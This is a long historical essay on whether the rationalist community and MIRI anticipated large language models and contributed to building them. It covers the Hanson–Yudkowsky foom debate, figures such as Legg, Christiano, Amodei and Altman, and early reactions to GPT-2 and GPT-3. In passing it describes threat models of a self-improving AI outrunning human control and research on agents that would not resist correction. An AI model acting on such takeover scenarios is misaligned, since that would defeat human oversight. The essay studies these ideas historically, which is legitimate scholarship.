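# Whether the rationalist community foresaw large language models, and whether it helped to build them

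## The community, its writers and the two questions

The rationalist community is a loose movement of writers, readers and organisations that formed in the 2000s around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members study how people reason badly and how they might do better. Many have argued for more than twenty years that artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake human ability and could kill everyone. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made powerful AI an everyday subject. Admirers credit the rationalists with foreseeing this. Critics, and some rationalists, think the community's money, contacts and ideas helped to build the technology it feared, and both views could be right.

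The community started on mailing lists. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky posted to one called "extropians", where people discussed nanotechnology and freezing the dead to revive them later. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, an early member remembers him arguing that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. He set up a separate list, SL4, for the most shocking level. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to February 6, 2000, while Kleske's *Rationalists* (2026), a critical primer on the movement, gives 2001. Members mainly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most mental work that people can do, and whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous.

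In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At that stage he wanted to build a "Friendly AI" as well as warn about unfriendly ones. The early member recalls that hardly anyone on the list could help with this because, in Yudkowsky's view, they did not know how to think well. So he began to teach reasoning, and his rationality essays were in part an effort to recruit people for AI work. The site's own *History of Less Wrong* describes the purpose as creating a culture that would keep finding and training safety researchers while he got on with the research.

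Those essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Its early contributors included the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used the blog to debate whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new forum, LessWrong, and some of its first users came from SL4. From 2010 he also published a long Harry Potter novel in instalments, with a hero who reasons like a scientist. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the organisation, and four named the novel. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander opened his blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013 and brought the community many readers who would not have finished Yudkowsky's essays.

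By then the rationalists shared members and donors with effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with money and careers. In the early member's words, EA "started to eat AI safety". EA also brought larger sums. Rice lists three grants in 2016 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder close to EA: $1,035,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning in workshops; $304,000 for a summer programme run by the center; and $500,000 for MIRI. The MIRI grant came with a note of "strong reservations" about the institute's technical research. The wider AI-safety community, made up of people and funders working to prevent catastrophe from AI, overlaps with both movements and includes many who belong to neither.

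### Who counts

The community has no membership list, and people disagree about who belongs to it. The journalist Tom Chivers, in his 2019 book on the rationalists, called the computer scientist Scott Aaronson a member. Aaronson replied in *Book Review*, a post on his blog, that he had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006 but had never considered himself a member. He added that he had since moved much closer to the community, partly because of progress in AI and partly because of who stood by him during an online quarrel.

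Recent critics count far more people as rationalists. Kleske traces the "intellectual DNA" of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable models, to the movement. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, writes that its alumni staff the labs, the safety institutes and the philanthropies, though he says explicitly that he is describing a social scene, not a secret society. If all these people count, rationalists contributed to modern AI almost by definition. By contrast, a commenter under Aaronson's post in 2019 doubted that rationalists had much influence on AGI research and pointed to academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

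This section divides people into three groups by their involvement in the community. The core consists of the people whose writing formed the community's views, and MIRI's staff. Participants are people who for a time posted, gave talks or interviews, or sat in on meetings. The third group adopted some of the community's ideas but left no record of taking part. Seven names come up often in arguments about the community and AI, and the evidence of their involvement varies a good deal.

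Yudkowsky clearly belongs in the community's core. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, also belongs there, because he has written on LessWrong since its early days and his long essays on AI are widely read there.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, took part in the community. *Machine super intelligence, 31st October* (2009), the notice for a talk he gave, mentions a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In August 2010 he spoke about an automatic test of machine intelligence at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, and the blog post *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010) described his talk as the most interesting there. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, he put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2028. The community gave Legg an audience and some recognition, but his forecast came from elsewhere. He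 told TIME in 2023 that he had formed this view more than two decades before, as a software engineer, after reading the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

Paul Christiano falls between the community's participants and its core. He studied quantum computing under Aaronson, who writes that Christiano "defected" to research on AI risk. In 2013 Christiano co-wrote a paper on logic and probability with Yudkowsky and others, which ties him closely to the community. His best-known work came later, at OpenAI.

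Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, is the hardest to classify. On October 27, 2013, as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he met Yudkowsky to discuss MIRI's strategy. The meeting also included Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director; Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. MIRI's published summary (MIRI 2014) describes Amodei, Karnofsky and Steinhardt as members of the effective altruism community. The three had come to complain about MIRI's strategy, and at the start of the transcript, which MIRI also released, Karnofsky explains that they often talked about how bad it was.

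The verdict on the community's foresight depends heavily on who counts as a member, as the disagreements that MIRI recorded show. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that pursued smiling faces instead of human happiness and ended up tiling the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found that class of failure implausible. They thought an "oracle-like" system that answers questions was relatively plausible, while Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard to build. Steinhardt expected that logical approaches would not scale up to human-level AI, but Yudkowsky insisted that a safe AI would need lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent statement of its goals. A decade later, hundreds of millions of people were putting questions to statistical systems. This is limited evidence about who was right, because the five were arguing about much stronger machines than today's chatbots. Still, Amodei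 and Steinhardt look better than Yudkowsky on question answering, which earns the community some credit if Amodei counts as a rationalist and reflects badly on it otherwise.

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, belongs to the outer circle, though his links to the community are well documented. Early that year he published two blog posts on the danger of superhuman machines. In the first, which a LessWrong user reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. In the second, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he mentioned "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments", a game that Yudkowsky had made famous. He also thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Amodei ("especially Dario"), Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who were three of the five people at the 2013 meeting. Years later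 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI.

The evidence about Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, is one email. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted sent Elon Musk, another founder, a Slate Star Codex essay against giving AI technology away freely. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and the same morning Sutskever summarised its argument fairly and wrote that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange, and OpenAI (2024) itself published the passage during its dispute with Musk. The email shows that Sutskever took a rationalist essay seriously when someone sent him one, but nothing in it suggests that he owed the community his interest in AI or his ideas about how to build it.

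The same definition of the community has to be used for its predictions and its contributions, because switching definitions can make the community look better or worse than it should. An admirer could credit it with Legg's and Amodei's foresight, then count only core members when asking who founded the companies. A hostile critic could count every founder who read Bostrom as a rationalist, but treat only Yudkowsky's mistakes as the community's forecast.

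### What a language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion of them. An LLM takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. To write, the computer picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

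Pretraining sets the model's numbers. The computer runs the model over an enormous body of text and scores its guess at each next piece. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that followed, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the computer adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the piece that comes next. Guessing well across all kinds of writing takes grammar, a great many facts and sometimes some reasoning, and models pick these up during training.

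Scaling means training in the same way with a bigger network, more text and more compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Researchers found that the average penalty falls smoothly as these grow, and that formulas called scaling laws fit the decline closely. The scaling hypothesis is the further claim that such growth is enough to produce general abilities, which formulas about average penalties cannot establish by themselves.

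A model fresh from pretraining continues text and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may carry on with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the model more helpful. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Most of the language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but RLHF makes that knowledge much easier to get at.

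### Three kinds of forecast, four kinds of contribution

"They predicted AI" can mean at least three things. A broad forecast is that AI will become very powerful, without specifying how or when. Yudkowsky made one on SL4 when he argued that AGI would come and would be dangerous by default. A method forecast identifies the technique that will succeed, which in this history is large neural networks trained on text. Branwen made one in 2020, when he argued from GPT-3 that making such networks bigger would keep working. Steinhardt's 2013 remark was perhaps half a method forecast, since he favoured statistics over logic but did not single out text or size. A dated forecast gives a date for a specific capability. Legg made one when he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

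These forecasts differ greatly in difficulty. The broad forecast was unpopular in 2000, but Kurzweil and plenty of science-fiction readers held it. A method forecast was hard even for the people who went on to build the systems. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI researchers were "doing pretty badly with language right now", and that large computing clusters mattered less than powerful ideas from top people. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders realised only in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute. Rationalists who missed the method before then did no worse than OpenAI's leaders, and any who predicted it deserve a lot of credit.

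Contributions also differ in kind, and money is the easiest to trace. The investor Peter Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, invested in DeepMind in 2010. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, he was comfortable doing so partly because hardly anyone else would. Introductions leave fewer records. One came through the 2010 Singularity Summit, which is how Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis reached Thiel.

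Ideas can move a founder to act, sometimes in ways the people who proposed them would hate. Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop its development, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was coming anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The remaining kind of contribution is technical work, and the obvious example is Christiano's part in developing RLHF.

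That leaves two questions, and each needs an exact form:

1. How much of the rise of large language models did people in the community predict, in public and before most experts agreed, taking broad, method and dated forecasts separately?
2. How much earlier did large language models arrive because people in the community, or people acting on its ideas, supplied money, introductions, motives or technical work?

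The answer to the second question is the counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much sooner large language models arrived because of the community. It can be far smaller than the contribution looks. If another investor would have paid DeepMind the same sum three months later had Thiel declined, his investment sped up the work by about three months. If nobody else would have paid, it may have sped up the work by years. The speed-up could even be negative, if the community's warnings held some researchers back for longer than its money and contacts hurried others along.

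## What rationalist writers expected of neural networks before GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model, in February 2019. By then Yudkowsky had been writing about AI for roughly twenty years. His best-known comments on neural networks come from a few weeks in late 2008, when he was debating Hanson on Overcoming Bias. People who think he missed the method that worked quote these posts, and so do people who defend him.

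### Yudkowsky's posts of 2008

In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* dates to 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky complained about how neural networks were marketed. "Connectionist" is an older word for AI that uses neural networks, while logical AI has programs reason from knowledge written as logical statements. Promoters of neural networks argued that logic had failed for decades, so the answer must be its opposite. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can learn what will succeed from the failure of a thousand logical systems. He added that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, but he drew no conclusion from that either.

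Yudkowsky praised the mathematics of neural networks. The earliest networks, from 1957, had one layer of adjustable weights and could learn only simple distinctions. More layers would help, but nobody knew how to adjust the inner weights until backpropagation was invented, which Yudkowsky dated to 1974. The method starts from the error in the network's output and calculates, layer by layer, how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. Engineers still use it in pretraining. Yudkowsky compared the step from logical syllogisms to backpropagation with the step from Aristotle to Newton. The idea looked so obvious in hindsight that he would have guessed it took three days at most to find, but it took seventeen years. He concluded that people who thought AI was thirty years away had no excuse for putting off the theory of how to make it safe.

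One passage by Yudkowsky looks worse now than it did then. Someone at a conference had told him that Google's Arabic translator was a triumph for the new approach, because nobody on the team spoke Arabic and the program had learned from a huge amount of text. Yudkowsky answered that Google was probably using well-understood statistical algorithms, and that the team's ignorance of Arabic mattered no more than the fact that Deep Blue's programmers were poor chess players. He was roughly right about the algorithms, as Peter Norvig of Google confirmed to him at the same conference. But he treated the program as one more design among many, even though it had learned to handle a language from text alone.

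In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky attacked the most common reason for expecting neural networks to work, that brains are made of neurons. He wrote that a backpropagation network resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains may perform well because natural selection spent so long improving them, and that neurons may be a poor building material that evolution could not replace. The Wright brothers could calculate that their plane would fly without mentioning birds, he argued, but people who wanted to match the brain's calculations per second with a big computer had no comparable way to show that it would work. He challenged them to explain, without pointing to a human, why large amounts of computing power should have anything to do with intelligence.

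Yudkowsky's most quoted post on the subject is "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", of 7 December 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). An acquaintance asks whether he is using neural networks, and he answers "emphatically not". He then lists five ways people hope to build AI without understanding intelligence. One is to work out how many operations a brain performs each second, raise the money for a supercomputer that matches that speed, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it. That is fairly close to what OpenAI and its competitors later did, although they did not base their budgets on the brain's speed. Yudkowsky concedes that hopes of this sort are "not necessarily false". He thinks that copying a brain in detail, or rerunning evolution on a vast computer, would work eventually, but he does not say the same of running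 neural networks on a supercomputer. Even if the builders succeeded, he writes, they could not predict a good outcome, and for all they knew the AI would "go out and slaughter orphans".

Yudkowsky failed to predict that neural networks would be the method that worked, but he did not predict that they would fail. He argued that nobody had given a good reason to expect success, and that success without understanding would be dangerous. Still, a reader in 2008 would have come away expecting little from neural networks, and in the comments under *Logical or Connectionist AI?* Yudkowsky described himself as "no fan of neurons".

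### The debate with Hanson

The posts on neural networks were secondary to the debate about "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a single AI's runaway self-improvement, which he thought could take weeks or even hours. He and Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would be enormously important and would probably arrive this century, but disagreed about where ability comes from.

Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small features that accumulate inside it), and he expected most progress to come from content. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson argued that if any small group could have become dominant by improving its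 own tools, it was this one, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He thought useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so if AI was similar, no single project would get very far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought that architecture mattered most and that it depended mainly on deep insights. In a live rematch in 2011 he guessed that about ten of them separated the AI of the day from something superhuman. His evidence was that humans, thanks to better-designed brains, outcompete animals that have been competing for millions of years longer. Hanson had already answered this kind of argument by imagining twenty powerful insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so gives the project just enough strength to find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million,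 which Hanson thought was still nowhere near enough. He also saw the history of AI as researchers rearranging a few old architectures in systems "starved for content", rather than as a run of such insights.

This is why Hanson admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand as logical statements. He expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought most of Cyc was bogus. He proposed testing such a system by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. He said Cyc might be able to count but would contain no knowledge of the real world.

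The exchange most relevant to language models was about babies. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby doesn't get raw data. Hanson agreed that it does, but said that genes also predispose the baby to look for certain patterns, and that adults tell children many things outright. Yudkowsky replied that he pictured an AI in much the same way, with less built in at the start. Hanson thought this would not get very far without a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

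### Which side language models bear out

Engineers make a language model by feeding raw text into a fairly simple architecture, with hardly any facts about the world built in. On that description, Yudkowsky wins the argument with Hanson. Zack_M_Davis, a LessWrong commenter, points out that Hanson was even more clearly wrong about Cyc. Hanson predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. The opposite happened, and the builders of language models did not need Cyc.

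Yudkowsky later claimed more than this, telling Richard Ngo, an AI-safety researcher, that he had argued a single architecture would generalise across many domains, whereas Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in them. He said GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a claim-by-claim review of the debate, includes a search for this argument in the book's roughly 700 pages. The reviewer found Yudkowsky saying that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but found no clear statement that a simple architecture would be enough. The book broadly supports his account, but the specific forecast seems to be missing from it.

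In Hanson's favor, language models are pretrained on the heritage he was talking about, in the form of text that people wrote over centuries. This heritage had looked less important in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that humanity's accumulated skill counted for little. Hanson replied that he had always allowed that narrow tools could make quick progress without such heritage. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II did start from human games, and GPT-4 learned from a significant share of everything people have written. If language models are a better guide to general intelligence than Go is, Hanson has the stronger case on this point.

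Hanson also did better on compute. In 2008 Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or maybe even one from 1996. Hanson wrote after the 2011 debate that AI succeeds when falling hardware costs let people "implement old methods more vigorously". AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fits his description well. Its makers took a known kind of network and used graphics chips to make it far bigger than it could otherwise have been. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the compute that researchers used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020, which comes to a factor of roughly 65,000 over eight years. Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers needed so much compute because of their own cognitive limits. That could be true, but anyone who planned around his 2008 estimate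 would still have badly underestimated the compute they needed.

Hanson was most clearly right about sharing between AI projects. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same architecture would form concepts independently and so effectively think in different languages. Hanson expected sharing to become easier as architectures converged, just as steam cars and other early variants had given way to a standard car. Nearly all the well-known language models now use the same architecture, the transformer, and engineers routinely take a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to a new task.

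How many insights it took depends on how one counts. GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few insights would be enough. Altman has described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which fits Hanson's view that progress would require many small ones.

The review puts Hanson slightly ahead, while Yudkowsky maintains that he came off better. Hanson's economics seem to have been a good guide to how an AI industry would develop, and Yudkowsky had a much better idea of which approach was a dead end. But neither of them forecast a network that learns by predicting text. Zack_M_Davis warns that asking whose outlook made events less surprising is very different from scoring forecasts. Language models have not settled the question Hanson and Yudkowsky set out to debate, which was whether a single AI could leave the rest of the world behind in weeks.

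### Why MIRI left deep learning aside

MIRI's research followed fairly directly from what Yudkowsky expected. At the end of the debate, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's reasoning as he understood it. An AI might go from weak and unnoticed to unstoppable within a few weeks, and its values while weak would reveal little about its values once strong, so watching it carefully and fixing problems as they appeared would not work. Yudkowsky saw little choice but to design a theoretically clean architecture with values that people could predict almost to the point of proof, work out good values to put in it, and get developers to adopt both.

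In 2006 the institute still hoped to build such a machine itself, and its website asked for donations to create a self-improving AI. By the time MIRI published a technical agenda in 2014, it had turned to the underlying mathematics. Its researchers asked how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, how it could trust a successor smarter than itself, and how to build an agent that would not resist correction. They also worked on logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner that knows every consequence of its beliefs, so such a reasoner must give the statement "the trillionth digit of pi is 7" a probability of zero or one. A machine that has not done the calculation should assign it a probability of about one in ten. In 2016 MIRI researchers published a method for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time.

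These are questions about any ideal reasoner, whatever it is made of, which was much of their appeal to people who did not know how AI would be built. Deep learning fitted the programme badly because a trained network's knowledge sits in millions of numbers that nobody wrote, with no explicit statement of its goals for a mathematician to prove anything about. Yudkowsky also concentrated on theory because the seventeen years between the first simple networks and backpropagation suggested that theory could be slow, and it would have to be ready in time. MIRI hedged somewhat in 2016 by announcing a second agenda, on systems that resembled the machine learning of the time, but the foundational mathematics remained its best-known work.

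Even if the mathematics was good, a clean design would make the world safer only if someone could build it before others built a messy one, or if the theory also applied to the messy one. MIRI was betting that at least one of these would hold.

### Who expected learning machines to work

Legg made the most specific forecasts of anyone close to the community. At the end of 2009 he wrote on his blog that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, that his mean estimate was 2028, and that he was 90% confident it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. A year later he kept that forecast and predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned rather than programmed. His 2011 interview with LessWrong was consistent with these posts.

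No single system of that description existed at the end of 2018, even at Legg's own company, DeepMind. He was right that machines would learn such abilities, which most people on LessWrong were not saying in 2010. His reasons were partly good. He correctly expected computing power to keep growing, but he was also enthusiastic about recent neuroscience and expected to assemble AI from parts that imitated the brain. Branwen later called Legg the one exception to a general mistake about the timing of deep learning, and added that researchers have since dropped most of DeepMind's brain-inspired work and that the transformer owes little to biology. Legg's main forecast is not due for another two years, and it looks far less eccentric now than when he made it.

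The argument from computing power is older than the rationalist community. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much calculation the retina performs, scaled the figure up to the whole brain, and got about 10¹³ operations per second. By extending the trend in hardware, he predicted strong AI around 2010. Yudkowsky mocked this sort of reasoning in *Failure by Analogy*, and his objection was sound to the extent that an estimate of computing power doesn't show what program to run. Moravec's date was also too early. But he saw that AI would have to wait for hardware, and people who followed him would have been right to watch computing power.

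Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, had stronger evidence to offer by 2010. That year, two years before AlexNet, his group in Switzerland set a record on a standard test of reading handwritten digits. They scaled up an old method, plain backpropagation, using more layers, more training images and graphics chips to speed up the work. The result persuaded few people. Branwen, who was interested in neural networks at the time, remembers them as astonishingly unimpressive in 2008. He thought they had to work eventually, since humans are neural networks, but reading digits did not suggest that they would work soon.

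Around 2011 a LessWrong member, Alexander Kruel, asked a series of researchers about the arrival and dangers of human-level AI. Some of them called the date unknowable or doubted that human-level AI was possible at all. Some forum users exaggerate when they remember the replies as a nearly unanimous dismissal, with Schmidhuber the only expert who thought AI might come within a lifetime, since at least Legg was in the series too. The interviews support the community's broad forecast, because its members took human-level AI seriously when many specialists would not. They do not support its forecast about method, because the interviewee most committed to neural networks was from outside the community.

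Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, published in June 2015, was probably the first prominent LessWrong post to argue at length for learning machines. Cannell argued that most of the brain is one general learning system which acquires its skills from experience. Many of the forum's readers had instead picked up from evolutionary psychology the view that the brain is a collection of specialised modules, each shaped by natural selection for its own job. Experiments on newborn ferrets support Cannell's view. When scientists rerouted the animals' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process sight. If he was right, engineers could build a large general learner and train it, without working out the design of each module.

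Cannell has said that he changed his mind about neural networks sometime between 2010 and 2014. He came to see gradient descent, which uses backpropagation to adjust a network's weights repeatedly so that its error falls, as a reasonable approximation to ideal Bayesian updating. He also concluded that very large networks seldom get stuck in bad solutions, which had been a standard worry when networks were small. This comes close to forecasting the method, about four years before GPT-2, but it leaves out text because Cannell was reasoning from the brain and not from language.

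Christiano's *Prosaic AI alignment*, from November 2016, was more cautious about what would happen and had more practical consequences. By "prosaic" AGI he meant AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, for instance by training much larger versions of existing neural networks. He thought this was plausible but did not claim to know that it would happen. If it did, it might happen soon, because it would not depend on an unknown breakthrough. Safety researchers could also start working on it at once, using existing systems. MIRI's programme assumed that safety required a deeper theory of intelligence, whereas Christiano was asking what to do if AGI arrived before anyone had one.

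By the end of 2016, some capable people on the forum and close to it advocated the right general method, but they were a minority, and MIRI's main research was still on other approaches.

### Yudkowsky's admissions and his critics

Yudkowsky has been fairly open about what he did not foresee. In a 2021 discussion, Ngo asked him whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about the capabilities that would precede AGI. Yudkowsky said that none came to mind, and that his picture of the future did not imply that he should know what those capabilities would be. He counted GPT's progress as some evidence for Amodei's outlook, because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like it. But he did not believe that simply scaling the GPT design to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, would produce human-equivalent performance.

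He went further in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In August 2025 he added that easy conversation with machines had surprised him. Both admissions concern what neural networks can do, so they matter to the argument about how to read his older posts.

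Cannell has accused Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong of "groupthink" against neural networks. He thinks many members still took their ideas about AI from Yudkowsky's old essays when they should have been reading the deep-learning literature. Branwen replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. According to Branwen, Yudkowsky mainly objected that nobody could see inside them well enough to trust them with great power, so a more mathematically tractable design would be safer. Branwen says Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, as were Branwen himself and pretty much everyone else on LessWrong who looked at neural networks then. He attributes his own later success to following the research closely.

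Branwen is right about the wording of the posts. The worry about inscrutability has also held up well, since researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside a large network. But "safer, not better" is incomplete, because a man who says that GPT-4 went further than he expected the method to go had low expectations of its abilities as well as its safety. Cannell also answers that preferring a safer method does not help much if no other method ever had a chance. This seems the strongest point on his side. It is harsh on a programme that began before anyone could know this, but by 2016, four years after AlexNet, it was a fair objection to put to MIRI.

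*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) is the best-known criticism of Yudkowsky's wider record. Yudkowsky had published an essay that treated death from AI as virtually certain, and Ben Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate because it was Yudkowsky's. He argued that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. When he was about twenty, for example, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade or so. Some people dismissed this as the equivalent of a silly school essay, but Garfinkel replied that few young people start an organisation and spend years acting on such a belief, and that this one closely resembled what Yudkowsky was now saying about AI.

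He had said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked. After a long argument in the comments, he also conceded that he had not shown how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's achievement in developing many of the original arguments about AI risk. He stood by the charge of overconfidence, and added that being early is weak evidence of being reliable, because one way to be early is to believe something before the evidence supports it.

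Ngo objected that a mixed record comes with working on something new. He argued that people who make no bold claims have no embarrassing ones on record, but that they also did not come up with the arguments about AI risk. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to discount the confidence and keep the general direction of Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel answered that a thinker can be unusually original without his probability estimates deserving unusual weight.

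Yudkowsky would have been worth listening to in 2005 on whether AI deserved serious attention, but Legg or Schmidhuber would have been better people to ask in 2012 about which kind of AI to study.

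## How the forums received GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2021

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on the text of eight million web pages. People on the forums had previously based their arguments about neural networks on brains, hardware trends and the history of AI. Now they could read what a language model wrote, and a few of them quickly saw how much GPT-2 mattered.

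### Alexander's posts on GPT-2

Scott Alexander wrote about GPT-2 on Slate Star Codex within about a week of the announcement. His post, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, discussed a story that GPT-2 had continued from one sentence about Legolas and Gimli charging some orcs. In the continuation, Aragorn and Gandalf appeared, and the heroes won and made solemn speeches afterwards. But the details were muddled: Gimli was in the thick of a battle he took no part in, and there seemed to be two Rings.

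Alexander thought GPT-2's writing resembled a dream. According to a theory popular in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input. It corrects these predictions against the world while awake, but during sleep they continue uncorrected, much as GPT-2 continues a prompt. Alexander admitted that he did not follow the neuroscientists' account of why this should produce dream logic, and suggested that bad prediction machines might just sound that way.

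His more important claim was that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world". He argued that GPT-2 only had to learn which words appear in essays about the American Civil War, but that in doing so it had formed a rudimentary model of how the war worked.

Alexander went further in "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", which the SSC Podcast (2019) carried on 21 February. A machine-learning researcher had written to him that GPT-2 was a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet and served it back as slurry. Alexander replied that people do the same. He gave the example of plagiarism, where a careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one changes a few words, and the best keeps only the underlying idea, at which point nobody calls it plagiarism. He thought GPT-2 was worse at this than a human brain because it was less powerful, but he did not think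 it was "doing a different thing".

OpenAI's own results gave him some support. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) reported tests of GPT-2 on translation, summarising, reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, none of which it had been specifically trained to do. GPT-2 did poorly, but larger versions mostly scored higher.

GPT-2's dreamlike prose was weak evidence for Alexander's inference that it worked like a brain, because two systems can produce similar mistakes for different reasons. He also didn't say how much bigger a model would have to be before it could do anything in particular. In March 2019 the blog Interweave Consulting summed up his position as the view that AGI was in some sense a linear extrapolation of GPT-2. Its author disagreed, seeing no important architectural precursor of a powerful AI in GPT-2. But Alexander was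 right about the direction of development, since the systems that followed were direct descendants of GPT-2.

Others in the community also responded quickly, and they did not all agree. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin pointed out errors in OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The story gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and traced their origin to humans mating with unicorns. She argued that readers who skim miss such errors, so a fluent sample was poor evidence of thought. *Implications of GPT-2*, a short LessWrong post, suggested that if a later version could converse well enough to pass for a person, people could have it imitate a whole organisation of AI-safety researchers working on the problem.

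### Branwen's case for scale

GPT-3 came out at the end of May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern Branwen commented on it in his newsletter, *May 2020 News*, and the commentary grew into *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the community's most influential essay on language models. He kept adding to it for months, so some of its remarks about OpenAI's rivals date from that autumn.

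He began by explaining why predicting text should produce anything like intelligence. He measured a model's error in bits per character, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone would still need to ask to learn the next character. The figures below are his illustrations, based on watching small networks train.

| Error, bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
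| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| About 5 | Some letters are commoner than others, and spaces come every few characters |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words keep company, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Word order that carries meaning, such as who was president after whom |
| 1 to 2 | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | Human-level prediction |

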